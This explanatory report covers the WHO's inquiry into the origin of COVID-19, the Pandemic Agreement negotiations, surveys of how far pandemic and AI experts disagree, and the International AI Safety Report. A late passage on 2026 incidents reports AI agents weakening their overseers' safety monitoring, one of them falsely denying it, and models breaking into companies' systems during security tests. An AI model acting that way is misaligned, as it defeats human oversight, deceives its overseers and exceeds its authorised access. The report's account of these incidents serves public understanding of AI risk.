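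WHO Director-General Tedros distanced himself from the ranking on the day the report came out. He called the report "a very important beginning" but not the end (UN News, 2021). He did not think the team had examined a possible laboratory accident thoroughly enough, and he said that all hypotheses remained open. He also said the team had described difficulties in getting raw data, a remark that McGregor (2021), in *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*, treated as an accusation against China. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, complained the same day about delays and missing data.

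Tedros thereby weakened a study the WHO had convened, but endorsing it would probably have done more damage, because the WHO would have vouched for laboratory records it had never seen. In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories. A Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the plan as arrogant towards science, and the second phase did not take place.

### What SAGO could assess

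The WHO turned instead to a standing body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose 27 members came from 27 countries and served in a personal capacity. One member, rather than half, came from China. SAGO met 52 times and delivered its main conclusions in June 2025 in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*.

| Possible origin | Joint study, 2021 | SAGO, 2025 |
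|---|---|---|
| Directly from bats or another animal reservoir | Possible to likely | Best supported by the available evidence, together with the next route |
| Through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely | Best supported, together with the previous route |
| Imported frozen food | Possible | No new evidence in favour |
| Laboratory or fieldwork accident | Extremely unlikely | Impossible to assess, so neither ruled out nor proven |
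| Deliberate manipulation followed by an escape | Not considered | No scientific evidence that favours it over natural evolution |

The assessment of a laboratory accident changed because SAGO refused to rate the hypothesis without the records needed to test it. SAGO had found no new evidence of a leak. Its refusal was a better use of scientific authority than the 2021 rating because readers could see exactly what was not known and why.

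SAGO listed three sets of information that the WHO had requested from China and not received: more than 500 genetic sequences from patients infected early in the pandemic; details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, the farms they came from and how investigators had tested them; and laboratory records on research, safety procedures and staff health. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reported widespread criticism that the assessment broke no new ground. The criticism was accurate, but it was hard for SAGO to break new ground without this information.

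The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked to be left off the report's list of authors. A fourth member did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. One of the remaining 23 authors, from Cuba, objected in a footnote to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. In its own white paper, published in April 2025, the Chinese government had declared the search within China finished and blamed imported frozen goods.

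### The case for each origin

Scientists who favour a natural origin start with the market, where many of the first known patients had worked or visited. Patients with no known link to it also tended to live nearby. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, put the chance of a laboratory virus producing this pattern by coincidence at 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and DNA from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it. There is also a precedent from the first SARS outbreaks, when Chinese authorities culled animals at a Guangdong market and found the SARS virus in 14 of the 18 they tested.

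Sceptics reply that doctors found cases near the market partly because they were looking there. An early definition of the disease accepted a link to the market in place of one of the clinical signs. Investigators also tested 457 animals in and around the Huanan market and found none infected. But this is weaker evidence because the tests covered few animals of the susceptible species, and traders had probably removed many before the sampling began.

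Those who suspect a laboratory accident point out that the pandemic began in a city with a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, far from the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives. In 2018 that centre was a partner in an American grant proposal to put a furin cleavage site into bat coronaviruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that helps a virus enter human cells. The virus that causes COVID-19 has one, unlike its known close relatives. The US agency that received the proposal rejected it, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work. SAGO noted that other coronaviruses have acquired similar sites in nature. It found that natural evolution could readily explain the virus's features, but added that biology alone does not rule out a man-made origin.

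Both explanations lack crucial evidence. Nobody has found an animal that carried the virus before the first human cases, or shown that a laboratory held the virus or a direct ancestor of it. The closest known bat virus matches about 97 per cent of the genome, and the remaining difference would have taken decades to evolve. Most virologists who study the question favour a natural origin, while the US government asserts a laboratory origin on the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025).

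Events in 2026 have produced more political dispute than new evidence. On 29 July a US Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had led American research on infectious diseases. He invoked his constitutional right to silence more than 100 times (Anderson, 2026, *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*). In response, *Open the Files* (Harrison and Sachs, 2026) called for an independent inquiry with the power to compel evidence. Such an inquiry could obtain American grant files and emails but would have no power over records in Wuhan.

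### Disputed facts and missing records

Some of this disagreement would exist even if every government were open. American intelligence agencies could share secret material with one another but still reached different conclusions. In 2023 four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, and two could not decide. The CIA, one of the undecided two, came to favour a laboratory incident in January 2025, with low confidence. All the agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. Much of their dispute was about how to weigh the same incomplete evidence.

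A refusal to share records causes a different problem, because scientists then cannot start to resolve their disagreement. Chinese investigators swabbed the market in January 2020, for example, but foreign scientists obtained the genetic data only in 2023. Within weeks they had found the raccoon dog DNA. This settled whether susceptible animals had been at the market, though not where the virus came from, and the argument moved to whether those animals had been infected.

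Other governments have also withheld material. The United States did not give the WHO the data behind its intelligence assessments, and Germany replied that its report was still being prepared. These refusals matter less than China's because the two governments hold mainly secondhand evidence about events in Wuhan, but they help China present the WHO's requests as one-sided.

China's refusal, which many people take as a sign of guilt, is strong evidence of a laboratory accident only if China would have been much less likely to refuse after a natural spillover. Suppose a government has a 95 per cent chance of withholding its records after an accident and an 80 per cent chance after a natural spillover. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability of an accident only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. These figures are invented, but the chance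 of withholding records after a natural spillover could well be high. SAGO notes that Chinese law prohibits the trade in wildlife at such markets, so records of a natural spillover might embarrass officials too.

The accusations probably made openness less likely. By the time scientists asked for the records, American politicians were demanding that China pay compensation, so releasing the records was risky for China whatever they contained. But the accusations cannot excuse all of China's secrecy, because it had restricted publication of research on the origin by the spring of 2020, well before the joint study. A better-designed panel would have had the same trouble getting access. SAGO was more independent than the joint team and had less access, which suggests that it can be hard for a panel to have both legitimacy in the eyes of outsiders and cooperation from the state it is examining.

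### Public trust

The WHO entered the origin dispute with considerable public support. In the summer of 2020 the Pew Research Center surveyed 13,273 adults in 13 countries outside the United States. In the median country, nearly two thirds thought the WHO had handled the pandemic well, while 37 per cent thought China had and 15 per cent thought the United States had.

Trust in scientists also held up in most places. In the 2020 Wellcome Global Monitor survey of about 119,000 people in 113 countries, 43 per cent said they trusted scientists "a lot", up from 34 per cent in 2018. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries, mostly in 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall.

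In the United States, by contrast, Pew found that the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023. It rose slightly to 76 per cent in an October 2024 survey of 9,593 adults, with 88 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans expressing such confidence. Opinion on the WHO was even more divided by party. In an April 2024 Pew survey of 3,600 American adults, about six in ten thought that their country benefited from membership, including about 80 per cent of Democrats but below 40 per cent of Republicans.

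None of these surveys isolates the effect of the origin inquiry. Americans were also arguing about masks, school closures and vaccines, and people can trust scientists without trusting an agency that answers to governments. The surveys suggest a partisan loss of trust in the United States, which was the WHO's largest funder, and make a worldwide collapse of trust in science unlikely.

### The American withdrawal

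On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The order cited the organisation's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states, and American payments far larger than China's. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. Argentina also announced that it would leave.

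The origin inquiry cannot have been the main cause of the US withdrawal from the WHO, because Trump first gave notice in July 2020, half a year before the joint team reached Wuhan. President Biden cancelled that notice in 2021. The science had changed little in the less than a year between the two decisions, so the WHO's standing in Washington seems to have depended mostly on who was president. The inquiry gave the WHO's critics a better argument, though, because the joint report seemed to confirm that China could influence its findings.

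In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth below the original plan, and the organisation cut staff heavily. At the same meeting, members agreed to raise their own compulsory contributions by 20 per cent. Governments rarely pay more to an organisation they have stopped believing in, so this decision may be better evidence of the WHO's remaining authority than opinion polls.

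### New rules and an unfinished annex

WHO members also agreed on two sets of rules. The first was a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, adopted in June 2024 and in force since September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the existing one. It applies when an infectious disease is spreading widely or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires faster joint action. The amendments also require each state to name an authority to carry out the regulations. They do not give the WHO the power to inspect a country without its consent, which the origin inquiry most obviously lacked. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

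The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. The United States had left the negotiations. The agreement commits its parties to strengthening disease surveillance and health systems, and to helping poorer countries make and obtain vaccines. It also states that the WHO cannot order a country to impose lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

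No state has signed the pandemic agreement yet, because it opens for signature only after the assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, according to the negotiators' report quoted by the Third World Network. It then needs 60 ratifications. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

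Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals they considered in July, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and binding contracts with users. They differ on where samples and data should be held, the conditions for using them, and when a company's duty to share benefits begins. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* attributes part of the deadlock to the main agreement's lack of firm commitments to share technology and know-how.

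In September, the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and what a country must do when it detects one, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). After another round in November, they reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 assembly, as the WHO reported in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

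In January 2026 India reported two cases of Nipah, an often fatal virus carried by bats, in West Bengal. The WHO considered the risk of international spread low and advised against restrictions on travel or trade. Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and others stepped up health checks at airports but did not close their borders to Indian travellers. They followed the WHO's advice much more closely than governments had in early 2020. But with only two cases, following the advice required almost no sacrifice, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would respond to a fast-moving epidemic.

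### Agreement without an agreed origin

States could adopt the Pandemic Agreement without settling the origin because most of its measures make sense whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. The agreement covers both the spread of disease from animals and laboratory safety. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, leaned towards a laboratory origin at a lecture the agency hosted, but he thought the answer probably did not matter for policy and governments should guard against both dangers, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH hosts lecture making the case*. A government that considers each origin reasonably likely has good reason to prepare for both, and all governments had seen the harm a pandemic does.

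The agreement also created no right to investigate an outbreak on a state's territory without that state's consent. This was the question on which China was least likely to compromise, and leaving it out let China support the agreement without reopening the dispute over Wuhan. This made the agreement easier to reach, but if another pandemic began in a secretive country, investigators would face much the same obstacles as in 2021.

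Governments also gave up little by adopting the treaty, since it bound nobody until the annex was finished and enough parliaments had ratified it. The negotiations stalled once governments had to decide who would hand over samples, who would receive vaccines and who would pay. They disagree because their interests differ, and proof of where the virus came from would not settle how many doses a country should receive in return for a sample.

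## How far experts disagree about pandemics and about AI

Scientists could not settle where the COVID-19 virus came from because records were missing, but they also disagree about questions on which nobody is withholding information. AI experts are reputed to disagree especially deeply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known guesses at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or something comparably permanent. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the chance at zero, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, at about 50 per cent, and the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100 per cent.

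Famous experts are a poor sample of their profession, because journalists seek out striking opinions. Surveys suggest that specialists in both fields mostly agree on existing measurements but disagree about events that have never happened. AI experts look more divided largely because so many of the questions they get are about the future.

### Surveys of pandemic specialists

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, is a way to find out what a group of experts can agree on. Organisers send the experts a list of statements, which each expert rates and comments on privately. The organisers then report the anonymous results to the whole group, revise the statements and ask again. This lets experts disagree with senior colleagues without contradicting them in a meeting, and change their minds without embarrassment.

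*A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (Lazarus, Romero and colleagues, 2022) reports a Delphi study of 386 specialists from 112 countries and territories. After three rounds, the panel had produced 41 statements and 57 recommendations, and only six of the recommendations drew more than 5 per cent disagreement. One statement described the virus as airborne, which the WHO had denied in March 2020.

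Some of this near-unanimity comes from the method, since organisers reword statements until most people can accept them. Several of the most popular recommendations, such as improving communication and rebuilding public trust, are also hard to oppose. The study is good evidence that specialists in many countries shared aims and accepted the same basic science. The organisers did not ask them for probabilities, which is where disagreement usually shows.

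*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 168 specialists in 47 countries, nearly all of them virologists or epidemiologists, for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77 per cent, and the median was 90 per cent. A quarter put it at 96 per cent or higher, but one in five put it at 50 per cent or lower.

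Virologists were somewhat more confident of a natural origin than epidemiologists, though the difference could be due to chance. Specialists who knew more of the research on the question gave much the same answers as those who knew less. About half of the specialists thought major gaps in knowledge remained, and only 12 per cent wanted no further research.

The survey also complicates the argument that the cause hardly matters for policy. 74 per cent of the specialists would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection in a future pandemic if the cause turned out to be a research accident, and 46 per cent would if it turned out to be natural.

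Only 15 per cent of the 1,138 people invited gave usable answers, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. To protect scientists from retaliation, Ackerman and colleagues also left out countries that the advocacy group Freedom House rates as "not free", including China, whose scientists are closest to the evidence. But superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions and no stake in virology, reached a similar figure at about the same time. *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports that they gave a natural origin a 75 per cent chance.

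### Surveys of AI experts

The newest figures on AI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for May and June 2026. Under different assumptions about AI progress, participants estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of all people within five years.

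If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert sees a 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then, the figure is 10 per cent. In that case the median expert also attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

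Experts and superforecasters differ much less on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

Medians do not show how far individuals differ. Panel members often give a range of outcomes with probabilities, so the institute could separate each expert's own uncertainty from the differences between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, attributes about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty that individual experts express.

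Panel members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, although most individuals' ratings barely changed.

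*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Most respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

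One explanation is that the arguments convince people who read them. It is just as possible that people who are already worried read more about safety, or that sceptics see no reason to learn the vocabulary of a school of thought they reject. The survey does not show which explanation is right. In the COVID-19 survey, by contrast, familiarity with the research made little difference to opinions about the virus's origin.

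The most cited survey is older and much larger. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

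The same researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than any belief about AI. The newer panel has had trouble with wording too. One question asked members how their fellow panellists would judge AI progress in 2030, but the published report treated the answers as the probability of each outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

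These problems make it risky to compare a survey of virologists with a separate survey of AI researchers. It would be better to ask the same people the same questions about both dangers.

### The 2022 tournament on both dangers

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects estimated the chances of various disasters. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written reasons.

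Nobody can reward people now for being right about 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would say, and rewarded those who came closest. They call this reciprocal scoring. They hope that people who understand others' reasoning well are also good at judging distant events, but nobody has yet shown this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert, counting experts from all fields, saw a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Hadshar reports the forecasts on AI, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports those on disease. In the table below, "specialists" are experts on the danger in question. A catastrophe again means the death of more than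 10 per cent of people within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist | Specialist figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |
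| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by nearly 10 points for AI and about 2 for engineered pathogens. As a ratio, they disagreed most about extinction from an engineered pathogen, where the specialists' estimate was a hundred times higher. They nearly agreed about natural pathogens, at least on the risk of catastrophe.

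Superforecasters and specialists started from the same kind of historical record, which probably explains much of that agreement. Most teams began with how often disease had killed more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, and commonly arrived at about 0.3 per cent a year. This implies a chance of about 21 per cent (1 − 0.997^78) over the 78 years to 2100. They then argued over how far to adjust the figure for vaccines, air travel and ageing populations. Superforecasters ended at 3.63 per cent and specialists at 8.14 per cent.

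There was no such record for AI. Teams argued over whether machines could reach remote populations and whether they would have any reason to kill everyone. Some members pointed out that people would defend themselves, and others replied that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. In a later survey, participants reconsidered the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI specialists' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the two groups still differed sixfold under the same assumption about timing.

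Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when the truth will not be known for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

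The tournament's format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous members. The tournament did not test whether debate could narrow the gap on catastrophic pathogens, because the organisers feared that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas. They asked those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament.

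The samples also limit the comparison. Only seven biological specialists answered the final survey, compared with about 30 AI specialists. About 42 per cent of all experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, against 9 per cent of superforecasters, so the experts came disproportionately from a community already concerned about extinction. About half the experts dropped out. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The effect on specialists was probably smaller, but nobody measured it.

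Events have since tested some of the short-range forecasts. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance. Over all 38 questions with known answers, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-run danger, so the results do not show whose view of 2100 deserves more trust.

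### What divides sceptics from worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive discussion, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about one. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the discussion and the median worried participant spent 31, including video calls. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

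The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate explained little of that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding and lack of effort therefore explain little of the gap between the groups. However, the organisers picked participants for their disagreement, so the figures don't show how common either view is.

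The participants then looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. The institute illustrates how informative a good one was with a worried person who puts the risk at 25 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the estimate to 6.2 per cent. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7 per cent. (The average is still 25, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.)

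The best crux for both sides was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would narrow the typical gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most other good cruxes mattered to only one side. Sceptics looked for evidence of new lethal technologies or of AI systems harmfully seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

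The worried and the sceptical participants both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave similar odds, 40 per cent and 30 per cent respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

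### Four kinds of disagreement

These studies mix disagreements about measured facts, forecasts of systems nobody has built, what counts as evidence, and values. One well-known debate involves all four. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and create superhuman systems within a few years. In one of its two endings, AI exterminates humanity. The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", in which they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades.

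In November 2025, members of both groups published a statement of their common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. They hardly disagreed about measured facts. They expected AI models to reach top scores on most existing tests soon, but thought the same models might still fail at some mundane tasks. Disputes about how models perform end when somebody tests them, much as laboratories ended any doubt about the coronavirus's genome by sequencing it again.

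Their main dispute is over whether AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board will arrive soon. The statement says that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches that level, and that if such a system arrived soon, it would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will arrive soon, and they add that businesses adopt new technology slowly however good it is. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their production lines around them, which took decades. Kokotajlo's group replies that AI able to do research would speed up its own development. No existing measurement can settle the dispute, because it depends on systems that do not exist.

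The forecasts rest on different standards of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but forecasters of AI extinction have no past record or accepted theory to use, so they rely on personal judgement. Kokotajlo's group thinks careful reasoning about incentives and trends is still informative.

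The institute's 22 participants split similarly. Sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. This kind of disagreement is probably the hardest for a scientific panel to handle, because its members lack what Haas called shared tests of validity. The dispute over airborne spread was milder, since later outbreaks and air measurements could still settle it.

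Values determine what people want done about a given risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen society's defences and oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because they regard concentrated power as a danger in itself. Someone who accepts all their facts could still prefer tighter control. Surveys seldom ask about values, but the tournament asked participants how they would spend money to reduce different risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in nearly every case, although their estimates of the danger differed several-fold. One sceptic in the follow-up study saw no reason for policy to treat a 1 per cent chance of mass death differently from a 25 per cent chance.

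The joint statement's signatories reached practical agreement in a similar way, without either side having to give up its forecast. They think that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require transparency and learn to track the industry themselves.

### Disputes that the events of 2026 settled

Some forecasts have since come true. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, certified it the next day. Nobody can now reasonably claim that AI cannot do original mathematics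 at the highest level.

Progress in software was also faster than the panel expected. In the spring of 2026, its experts forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The year's incidents settled a narrower question by showing that AI agents in real use can act against their overseers' wishes without anyone asking them to. In October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Sceptics in 2023 had asked for real demonstrations of this sort, but these incidents do not prove that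 an AI can copy itself and resist shutdown.

They also leave the larger dispute open. Anthropic judged that its models had recklessly pursued their assigned task, and it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. A worried reader can see early signs of systems that will escape control, while a sceptic can see faulty products whose makers noticed and reported the faults. A proof in mathematics does not show how quickly hospitals or ministries will reorganise their work around AI, but it does make slow progress less likely. The panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid.

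### Whether AI experts disagree more

AI experts disagree more than pandemic experts on the questions governments most want answered, but the contrast is weaker when the questions are similar. Specialists in both fields largely agree on measured facts. When evidence about a past event was incomplete, virologists and epidemiologists ranged from near certainty that its origin was natural to near certainty that it was not. For unprecedented catastrophes, the tournament found large gaps between estimates for both AI and engineered pathogens. Which gap was larger depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

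None of these studies used the same measure of disagreement for both professions. The tournament's medians compare specialists with superforecasters, and seven biological specialists are too few to represent their field. Surveys with a response rate of 15 per cent may miss moderate opinion in either profession. The best reason to think that AI experts are more divided is therefore qualitative. Pandemic specialists have past epidemics to start from and tests that they all accept, whereas AI experts disagree even about whether the relevant precedent is electricity or the arrival of a more intelligent species.

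Pandemic forecasts are also beginning to depend on what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030. The institute and a partner organisation then tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and found that it already did.

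## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two expert assessments of AI addressed to governments. It gives ministers a common account of a field whose experts disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. It does this mostly by reporting measurements its writers agree on and describing disputes about the future without taking sides.

### From Bletchley to the second edition

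At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to develop an independent international report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government. Britain commissioned the report and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as its chair. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts.

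In October 2025 the team published a short Key Update because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. A second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and covers only evidence published before December 2025. It seems to be the latest publication in the series.

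### How a draft becomes a report

The 2026 edition names 33 writers. Its lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Outside specialists review early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to three groups:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, which has nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN;
- senior advisers, who are prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu;
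- companies and civil society organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs, run the secretariat.

Governments can comment on the report through their nominees but do not approve the text, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line. A nominee who dislikes a paragraph has to persuade the writers to change it. Skipping government approval saves a great deal of time. The 2026 edition came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence, while an IPCC report takes years. But a government that has not approved the report can ignore it without contradicting itself.

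Companies and government nominees reviewed the draft of the first full edition, and the writers acted on some of their comments. The UK government's statement that neither industry nor governments influenced the content therefore cannot be literally true, but it is fair if it means that neither group had a veto.

### Sceptics and worried researchers on one team

The contributors include people on both sides of the main dispute about AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", are respectively a writer of the report and a senior adviser to it. The other senior advisers include Hinton, who is far more worried than either of them, and Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about machines that pursue the wrong goals.

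The contributors have not resolved their disagreements. The interim report, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts expected, evidence for several risks has grown, and safeguards are getting better but remain insufficient. Kapoor and Hinton can both accept these findings because the findings give the direction of change without specifying how far it will go.

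Experts can also agree on how to measure a danger while disagreeing about its size. Bommasani, one of the 2026 report's writers, gives an example from earlier in the series. Experts disagree about whether it is dangerous to let anyone download an advanced model, but they broadly agreed to judge such releases by their marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond that of existing tools. This gives researchers something to measure, and a government can ask for the measurement whichever side it believes.

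### What AI might be able to do by 2030

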